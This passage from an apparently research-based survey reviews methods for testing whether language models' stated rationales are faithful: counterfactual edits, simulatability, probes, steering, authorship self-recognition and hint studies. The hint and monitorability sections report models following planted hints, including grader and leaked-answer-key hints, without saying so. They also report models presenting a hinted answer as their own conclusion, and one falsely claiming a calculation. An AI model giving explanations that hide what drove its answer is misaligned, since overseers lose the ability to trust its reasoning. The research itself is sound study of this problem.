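| Missing fact, rejected or unmentioned candidate | 34 : 18 | 15 : 18 | 51 : 25* |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected or unmentioned candidate | 19 : 9 | 11 : 9 | 36 : 9* |

The missing fact had more effect than the irrelevant sentence in every run, but for the rejected candidate the difference was significant only in run A. That result held when Rastogi left out any one model. It weakened when he compared only the pairs of sentences most similar in fluency, because the irrelevant sentences generally fitted the profiles less naturally. The significant result in the second row depended on a single model. The significant result in the third row disappeared when he excluded explanations that ranked the rejected candidate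 lower without saying that anything was missing.

The most robust result is that an irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when added to the rejected candidate than when added to an unmentioned one. The candidate that a model says it rejected tends to be its second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model choose it. Rastogi could neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Whatever the cause, a tester who added the missing fact without also trying an irrelevant sentence would have attributed some of this effect to the stated reason.

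In run A, adding the missing fact and adding the irrelevant sentence led to different outcomes for the rejected candidate in only 32 of about 380 items. The explanations for the other items aren't necessarily unfaithful, because a candidate can lack a relevant fact and also be a worse answer for other reasons. However, about 32 percent of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

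Scoring errors can also change the conclusions. Rastogi's first program for reading the models' replies recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17 percent of the replies he could check. With that error, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another approach is to measure simulatability, or how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a model's answer to one question and ask what the model will answer to a similar one. The observer, itself a language model, makes one prediction without the first answer's explanation and one with it. The normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

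gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 30 percent, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 possible percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five observers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, both questions came from real records that differed in at most two features. They criticise random insertions for producing unnatural text. They also criticise the edits in *Walk the Talk?* for changing one concept at a time and for sometimes describing patients whose details are medically inconsistent.

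Explanations helped the observers predict every model's behaviour. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or an extra 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It was lowest for moral dilemmas (6 percent on average) and highest for diabetes (43 percent). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models did not always answer the same question the same way. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave a gain of 36 percent, while knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have given 78 percent.

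Some explanations made the predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

A helpful explanation doesn't necessarily reflect self-knowledge, since any sensible account of an answer might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

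| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped slightly more than another model's, which provided 88 to 95 percent of the same gain. Most of the useful information therefore did not depend on special access to the model's workings. Part of the advantage may come from models seeing their own reasoning before giving an explanation, but the Gemma models had an advantage without reasoning first. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own processing or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

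Simulatability also differs slightly from faithfulness, because a rule can predict a model's answers without being the rule the model follows. For example, the schoolbook method of addition predicts Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 plus 59, although the model calculates it another way.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

If a model can identify what decided its answer, it should also be able to identify what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on simplified questions about income, house prices and heart disease. For instance, a model might judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each question had only two to four features, so the researchers could record the model's answer for every combination of values and find the smallest change that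 would reverse it.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always succeeded but usually changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 often made a house expensive by giving it the maximum size and number of rooms and floors. On average, the models found the smallest possible change 3 percent of the time. When asked for the smallest change, they found it 15 percent of the time but often changed too little to reverse the answer. On the income questions, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97 to 36 percent.

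Poor arithmetic cannot fully explain these failures, since o3 was always right when asked which of several changes was smallest. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model. The traces compared the sizes of possible changes correctly, but none addressed how the model itself would respond to them. Telling the model to predict its own answers barely helped.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about large models. Ten models were asked to edit film reviews or premise-hypothesis pairs just enough to reverse their own answers. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the larger models' edits also more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important.

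This improvement may reflect better task performance rather than better self-knowledge. Larger models are usually better at the tasks, so their answers tend to match the correct label. Turning a negative review into a positive one will then reverse the model's answer even if the model has no self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues also had models identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. These edits were smaller and closer to the human evidence, but less likely to reverse the answer.

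These results are compatible with the positive simulatability gains. A model may be able to report that a larger house is more likely to be expensive without being able to report the size at which its own answer would change. The first kind of report helps an observer predict many answers, but much of it is information about houses that another model would also provide.

### Training models to mention what changed their answers

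Researchers have also used counterfactual tests to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They added either a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, to a question. The model earned a reward for mentioning the addition in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Half the additions had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned all or none of them would have earned the reward only half the time.

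They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and scored them with the simpler correlational test. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.54 and Qwen 0.40. For hints, the reported scores are 0.66 and 0.61, up from nearly zero. The paper gives the same two figures for a different exercise, in which models learned to say whether an addition had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake. Models trained on that exercise still failed to mention the influence when explaining their answers.

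The improvement carried over to new question sets, with reported scores of up to 0.69, but transferred poorly between types of added text. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training only on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model improved on random words after training on hints. These results give little reason to expect that training on inserted words would make explanations of features such as rhythm or tone more faithful.

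Before training, the researchers also recorded which additions changed the models' answers, but they did not update these records afterward. If training altered how the models answered, some of the records became outdated, and part of the higher score could reflect those altered answers instead of better explanations.

### Changing the style of a text

The same method works for source attribution. Replacing every year with 2026, which barely affected Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts, was a counterfactual test. If a detector gives repetitive transitions as its reason for answering "machine", the tester can vary the transitions in a machine-written passage and add repetitive ones to a passage that a person wrote.

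Making both edits helps to separate the effect of the transitions from the effect of rewriting. For example, suppose that removing repetitive transitions lowers the probability of "machine" by 0.10, while adding them raises it by 0.20. If the transitions have the same effect *t* in both passages, and rewriting has the same effect *w*, then

*w* − *t* = −0.10 and *w* + *t* = 0.20

The transitions therefore account for 0.15 and the rewriting for 0.05. A tester who made only the first edit would have underestimated the effect of the transitions. Real passages will differ, so the tester should average over many of them.

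The tester then compares the rationales. If the detector's rationale still cites repetitive transitions after the tester has removed them, that claim is false, whatever caused the verdict. If the verdict stays the same but the rationale cites a new reason instead, the transitions were not necessary for the verdict, and the new reason needs its own test.

Style edits rarely change only one feature. To remove the transition from "The gas warms. This is why it expands." a tester might write "The gas warms, so it expands." This edit also merges two short sentences into a longer one, adds a comma and cuts the text from eight words to six. If the verdict changes, any of these differences could be responsible. Some features are easier to isolate. Changing "were" to "was" in "The book were interesting" corrects the grammar by replacing one word. But even adding a spelling mistake introduces a rare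 word.

A language model that makes the edits may also leave traces of its own style. A human-written passage with machine-written transitions is no longer entirely human-written, so the detector may have a good reason to change its verdict. To control for this, the tester can have the same model rewrite the passage without changing the transitions, and use that version for comparison. The tester can also change the transitions in several ways with different side effects, so that some versions have shorter sentences and others have longer ones. If the verdict moves in the same direction every time, sentence length is unlikely to be the cause.

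Real passages are harder to match than the medical records that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used. Two essays by the same person that differ in their transitions will usually also differ in subject, length and vocabulary. A simulatability test can still use unedited passages. An observer would see the detector's verdict on one passage and predict its verdicts on others, with and without the rationale. The tester could then replace the rationale with one that another model wrote for the same verdict, to see whether the detector's own rationale helps the observer more.

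## Tests that look for the basis inside the model

Researchers can avoid the side effects of rewriting a passage by studying the model's activations instead. Outsiders can do this only with open models, so most of the evidence comes from models smaller and older than the leading chatbots.

### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for each token form a list of numbers, *h*, usually thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

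P(property | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose *h* had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and *b* was −1. The total would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

To build a probe for repetitiveness, a tester has people label several hundred passages as repetitive or not, runs the passages through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. A program fits *w* and *b* to the labels of most of the passages, and the tester scores the probe on the remaining test passages by accuracy or AUC. Separate test passages are essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly even if the labels are random. The tester should also choose the layer without looking at the test passages, since the best of thirty layers will look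 good partly by luck.

### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model used it. For example, a model may encode repetition because this helps it predict the next word, but classify the source of the text by something else. The same doubt applies to the attention weights and word representations that Hicke and Mimno examined.

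A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to label words as nouns or verbs, their control task gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe should be able to learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

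selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe that scores 95 and 70 percent is more convincing, despite its slightly lower accuracy, because its selectivity is 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more flexible probes of similar accuracy.

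Critics have questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower for a random model than for a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

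A control can also test for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. In source attribution, a tester could shuffle the labels "human" and "machine" among passages of the same length. A probe that relied only on length would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

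A text-only baseline is a classifier that takes the words as input but not the activations. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence of anything beyond what the text already shows.

None of these controls reveals whether the model uses the information. For that, researchers use steering, which changes the activations along a direction *v* of length 1:

adding: *h* → *h* + *αv*

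removing: *h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The number *α* sets the strength of the intervention. A large *α* can produce activations that never occur naturally, so a changed verdict shows that the direction can affect the model but not that it normally does. Removal is a better test of normal use, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because other directions may carry it too. The tester can check for this by training a new probe after the removal.

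### A direction for claiming authorship

Among source-attribution tasks, researchers have studied self-recognition most closely with these methods. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked a small chat model from Meta whether it had written a given summary or continuation of a text. The model did better than chance on three of four collections, scoring 66 percent at best. The base model, which lacked the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, performed at chance on all four.

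The researchers first had to control for length, which the model used as a cue when choosing between two texts because its own were usually longer. After they cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it had mostly lost the ability to tell them from those of other chat models.

They then looked for a direction in the activations that represented authorship:

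1. They took 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had judged correctly and confidently.
2. They asked again with the answers labelled A and B, varying the wording and which letter meant "me". The model judged both texts correctly in 290 pairs.
3. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's own texts.
4. They removed the part of this difference that merely reflected a tendency to output particular words, such as "A", "Yes" or "I".

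Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing every text, whoever had written it. The effect was fairly specific. At the most effective layer, adding the direction did not make the model say "yes" more often in an unrelated task about people's names, although subtracting it strongly had a modest effect. Removing the direction reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, so the model normally relies on it to some extent. Removing it had no effect on the base model.

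The direction was much less informative about why the model claimed to have written a text. Its activation, averaged over the text's tokens and the model's layers, was slightly higher for the model's own texts. But it correlated only weakly with the probability of a correct verdict (about 0.11 to 0.14 in absolute value, or 1 to 2 percent of the variation). At the token just before the answer, its correlation with claiming authorship rose steeply in the middle layers and stayed high. The direction there probably represents the verdict more than the features of the text that led to it.

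The base model contained information about authorship that it did not use. Its activations along this direction were also higher for texts the chat model had written, but they were unrelated to its answers. A probe trained on the base model might therefore detect authorship even though the model's own answers were no better than guesses.

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the direction only to the tokens of the text, not to the answer position. When the model had to choose which of two texts it had written, this could make it change its choice. A general tendency to claim authorship cannot explain that result, because the model had to claim exactly one text either way. Removing the direction from the texts had a much weaker effect, lowering the probability of the correct answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Other directions must therefore carry most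 of the evidence.

Steering also affected the model's explanations. The researchers showed the model a chatbot's reply and asked whether it would say something like that. Without steering, the model said this was highly likely because the tone and language matched its training. When they subtracted the direction, it denied that it would say this and called the same tone too formal and investigative. The text was the same, although steering may have changed how the model registered its tone. When they removed the direction completely, the model again denied that it would say this, but described the tone as consistent with how it was programmed to respond. That reason supports the opposite answer, so it explains the denial poorly.

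### Signatures, entropy and surprise

Later studies found stronger signals of authorship. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, averaged a model's activations over all the tokens of a text:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ

A linear classifier then used *r* to tell the model's short news summaries from human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.99 even when the model could not see the article. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, worked about as well when the article was available, but without it the AUC fell to 0.48, no better than chance. These results show that the activations contain a strong signal, but the verdicts came from the trained classifier, not the model. Perplexity is also an easy baseline to beat, since it is a single number and the classifier learned from labelled examples.

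Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found a similar gap between activations and answers. Three models averaged only 39 to 49 percent accuracy when shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, although their activations differed systematically between their own texts and others. Editing the activations raised accuracy to between 66 and 88 percent. However, the edit pushed the model towards the answer that a separate calculation had already produced from the activations. The improvement therefore measures the accuracy of that calculation rather than the model's ability to report on its activations.

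Other researchers have tried to identify what the signal consists of. One candidate is surprise, which is −log *p* for a token to which the model had given probability *p*. Another is entropy, the surprise that the model expects on average from the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain what comes next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference, and neither did chat models with about two billion parameters.

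They also found activations that tracked entropy and surprise. A probe could easily read the entropy directions, but steering along them barely affected the model's actual entropy. Steering along the surprise directions did raise or lower it.

A model may still respond to its own text on one basis and report authorship on another. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. In one case, the model chose a food and described it. Before it reported, the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had supplied the beginning, apparently because the answer no longer matched the stored question. The researchers induced this mistake in all eight subjects they tried. Replacing only the part of the activations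 along the entropy and surprise directions did not change the report, while replacing only the rest had the full effect.

They suggest that this separation could explain a puzzling earlier result from Ackerman and Panickssery. In that study, the model assigned lower perplexity to its own texts than to human ones, yet perplexity barely predicted which texts it claimed as its own.

Entropy and surprise do seem to matter for some claims of authorship. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written one-sentence news summaries, some of which came from the same model playing characters such as a pirate or a librarian. The model claimed fewer of a character's summaries when its entropy on them was much higher than the character's own, with a correlation of −0.81 across 22 characters. But low entropy alone did not make the model claim a text, since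 it correctly denied writing famous texts it could predict almost word for word.

G. then steered the model along its main entropy direction while it judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. The table shows the average probability of the answer "Me":

| Steering | Own summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| All tokens, towards low entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All tokens, towards high entropy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
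| Only tokens before the summary, towards low entropy | little changed | 0.71 |
| Only the summary, strongly in either direction | 0.06 | low |

Steering could thus move the verdict across almost its whole range, but no single probe's readings on the summaries correlated with the verdict above about 0.58. G. concludes that the model spreads the signal over several partly redundant features, which together control the verdict although none captures it alone.

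The results could also mean that steering changed how readily the model claims any text as its own, rather than the evidence it takes from the text. Steering all the tokens made the model give the same answer for its own summaries and for human ones. Most of the effect came from tokens before the summary, and steering the summary alone never made the model claim a human one. The entropy direction could therefore set how much evidence the model requires, while other features distinguish its own summaries from human ones.

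G. also found signs that the model names famous human authors in a similar way, with the answer emerging at the same layers and token positions. If so, research on self-recognition may help explain how a chatbot identifies a columnist.

### What a faithful rationale would have to say

If a verdict depends on how predictable the text is, a short list of features may be unable to describe its basis. Suppose a model compares two possible sources, *A* and *B*, by adding up the evidence from each token:

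evidence = Σ log [*p*(token | *A*) / *p*(token | *B*)]

If each of 200 tokens contributes 0.05 to the log-odds, the total is 10, which favours *A* by about 22,000 to 1, yet each token multiplies the odds by only 1.05. Three quoted phrases of four tokens each would account for 6 percent of the evidence, so a rationale that presented them as decisive would mislead readers.

A faithful summary would be closer to "the wording throughout is what *A* would probably write". This is testable when the tester can read the model's probabilities, although it sounds as empty as "it reads like AI". The tester can calculate how predictable each passage is and check whether the verdicts match those calculations.

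Descriptions of style can still be faithful under such a summary, because a cheerful tone may be part of what makes a text predictable to a chat model. The texts that most strongly activated Ackerman and Panickssery's direction were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. A model that cited a friendly tone when claiming a text could therefore be citing a real cause. A tester could check this by comparing friendly and unfriendly texts that are equally predictable.

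Some differences between texts may be impossible to describe. Ardoin and colleagues steered two copies of a model with different random directions while they wrote. A second classifier, which read the model's activations on the finished texts, identified which copy had written each text almost perfectly for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the directions were random, there is little reason to expect that words exist for the difference. If a model based its verdict on such a signal, "hard to explain" would be a more faithful rationale than a remark about transitions.

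### How a model adds two numbers

Adding 36 and 59 is a simpler case because the possible methods are easy to describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer by the school method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model used parallel paths. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95.

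The model's explanation is partly right, since the school method also uses 6 + 9 to find the last digit. But it leaves out the estimate and describes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes another unfamiliar method in Llama 3.1 8B. That model adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, much as one might count months around a clock face.

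Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the tracing method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They train a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which represent recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer. They then test the graph by altering those features in the original model. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

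This evidence is stronger than evidence from a probe because it includes interventions, but it is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the computation. This limitation matters most when researchers find no sign of a calculation. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of the intermediate step it wrote down. When Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of a calculation. The claim was probably false, but the tools could also have missed the calculation.

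### Answers that the model computes as it writes

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs the intermediate results. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the steps, including B = 5, before the answer.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer. Each probe had to pick a digit:

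predicted digit = the digit with the highest score in *Wh* + *b*

*W* contains one row of weights for each digit. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the reasoning began predicted *A* correctly 18 percent of the time and *B* 51 percent. During the reasoning, probes for both variables exceeded 97 percent accuracy. The other eight models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer did not depend on, the probes never predicted its value reliably.

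The early probes could have missed an answer that the model stored in a form a linear probe cannot read. Kudo and colleagues therefore replaced activations with those from a different problem. Replacing them in the reasoning often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing them in the original question had little effect. They conclude that the written reasoning is faithful in this task.

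This result is compatible with the addition case. The line "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" accurately shows which result the model computed and used, but not how it added 2 and 3. The model could have used parallel paths, as Claude did.

The result may not extend to source attribution, because the arithmetic problems needed several steps and the prompt showed the model how to write them. Kudo and colleagues cite work in which a probe predicted the answers to some other tasks, such as questions about sport, before the reasoning began. A detector that recognises machine prose immediately would be more like those cases.

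### Hidden knowledge that is already visible

Probes sometimes appear to show that a model's activations contain information its answers don't reflect. The audit by Villuri and colleagues shows how easily a tester can overstate such a result. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to every logic question, but a probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

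Much of this information was available without a probe. The researchers calculated the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no":

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The margin was always positive, so the answer was always "yes", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. A cut-off above zero, which the researchers chose using other problems, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. For larger models, the probe added very little:

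| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

(The largest model's written answers were less accurate mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

Part of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. When the researchers removed the premises, leaving no way to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, apparently because some false conclusions were implausible on their own. When true and false conclusions used the same words in different roles, the AUC without premises fell to 0.592, while the AUC with premises was 0.915. The full probe therefore detected some reasoning from the premises.

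The visible text explained even more when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the features had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Weak answers were often obvious fragments.

The audit covers only small models and artificial problems, but testers can apply its method to attribution. When a model almost never claims a text as its own, as with GPT-5 in earlier tests, the tester should compare its probabilities of "yes" across texts before concluding that it has hidden knowledge. The same check would show how much of the gap Zhou and colleagues found comes from a badly placed threshold.

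### Probes against readers of the reasoning

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test whether activations reveal more about a model's behaviour than a careful reader can learn from its written reasoning. They trained several kinds of probe and a classifier that used only word frequencies in the reasoning. They also had GPT-5.2 read the reasoning and make the same judgements, with and without labelled examples.

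One task tests directly for an influence that the model's reasoning may not reveal. Qwen3-32B answered multiple-choice questions, some with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The professor's answer was always correct, so methods could not detect the influence by checking whether the model answered correctly. The researchers ran each question 50 times with the note and 50 times without it to see whether the note changed the model's answers. Each method had to judge from a single piece of reasoning whether the model had followed the professor or would have given that answer anyway.

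The score multiplies the share of influenced cases that a method detects by the share of independent ones it recognises, with a small adjustment in this task. Random guessing scores about 0.25. The researchers tested each method on questions like those used to develop it and on a different kind, about everyday physical situations:

| Method | Similar questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
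| GPT-5.2, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. It was the best method on the new questions, although it did worse than GPT-5.2 on the familiar ones.

The ranking of the methods changed from task to task. In predicting whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning, all the probes had AUCs above 0.90, even after training on other kinds of problem. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the main score because it nearly always predicted that Qwen would stop. In judging whether a user's stated preference had swayed the model's moral judgement, a linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 on familiar cases. Both fell to about chance when the subject changed to sarcasm, where the method based on word frequencies held up best.

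That last task also had a confound. The model tended to be less certain of its answer when the user's preference swayed it. Uncertainty alone identified the swayed cases with an AUC of 0.83 on the new subject, so a successful probe might be detecting uncertainty rather than deference to the user.

The probes and the word-frequency classifier did better on average than GPT-5.2 on unfamiliar data across seven main tasks. The classifier's success means that some of the useful information was in the written reasoning, in patterns that GPT-5.2 missed. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on the testbed, reports that no method was consistently best and that human reviewers often did no better than chance. A combination of all the methods did better than the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

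## Experiments in which the real reason is planted

When experimenters plant the reason for a model's verdict, they know it beforehand and can check the model's rationale against it directly, instead of having to infer the reason from edits, probes or careful reading. One way to plant a reason is to put a cue in the prompt and keep the cases where it changes the model's answer, as Alon and colleagues did with their hints. The other is to train a model to follow a rule, confirm that its choices obey the rule, and then ask it how it chooses.

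### Cues in the prompt

The first design comes from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the option the feature pointed to, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the feature.

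In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the design to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and scored the cases where the hint had changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

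Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which recounts both studies, extended the test to twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Across the five hints that added text, the models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of the 10,276 cases where they had switched to the hinted answer. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

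| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 54% |
| Markup around the question lists it as the key | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79% |

Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. A model that changes its answer at random has about a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted option. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to first place, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. It produced 186 switches from the same number of runs. If all 186 were accidental, and as many of the 650 switches in the first row were too, the acknowledgement rate for switches caused by the hint could be about 50 percent instead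 of 36. The last row would hardly change. A low rate is therefore hardest to interpret for hints that cause few switches.

DeepSeek-R1 had an acknowledgement rate of 75 percent in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the scoring method as well as the model.

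Someone who reads only a model's final answer can miss a hint that its reasoning trace mentions. A simple keyword search found hint-related words in about 88 percent of the reasoning traces but only 29 percent of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### Cues that take work to use

Most of these hints give the answer away at a glance. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested whether models also leave out hints that they have to work out. They replicated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer, so ignorance was unlikely to explain why it followed a wrong hint. The simple hint stated an answer in a tag. The complex hint gave a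 rule, such as a piece of modular arithmetic, that the model had to solve to find the answer. They measured

excess = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that pick the same option with no hint

Subtracting the second term removes the accidental matches that complicate Young's figures. For simple hints, the excess ranged from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always reported doing so.

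The proposed explanation is that a model which cannot solve the rule without written reasoning has to write out its working, and this reveals the hint. Dhoot and colleagues concede another possibility, that models are less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it explicitly. Their further tests, which compared each model's accuracy on the rules with and without written reasoning, also suggest that need is only a partial explanation. Even when a model could solve a rule without written reasoning, it followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30 percent of cases. Models apparently have a habit of writing out their working even when they don't need to, and training could strengthen or weaken that habit.

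Training can change how openly a model admits to following a hint, as a comparison of saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows. After it was trained to imitate worked examples, the model followed simple hints most often but was also most open about it. It often derived the right answer, noticed that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it would give the planted one anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion.

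### Cues that arrive through tools

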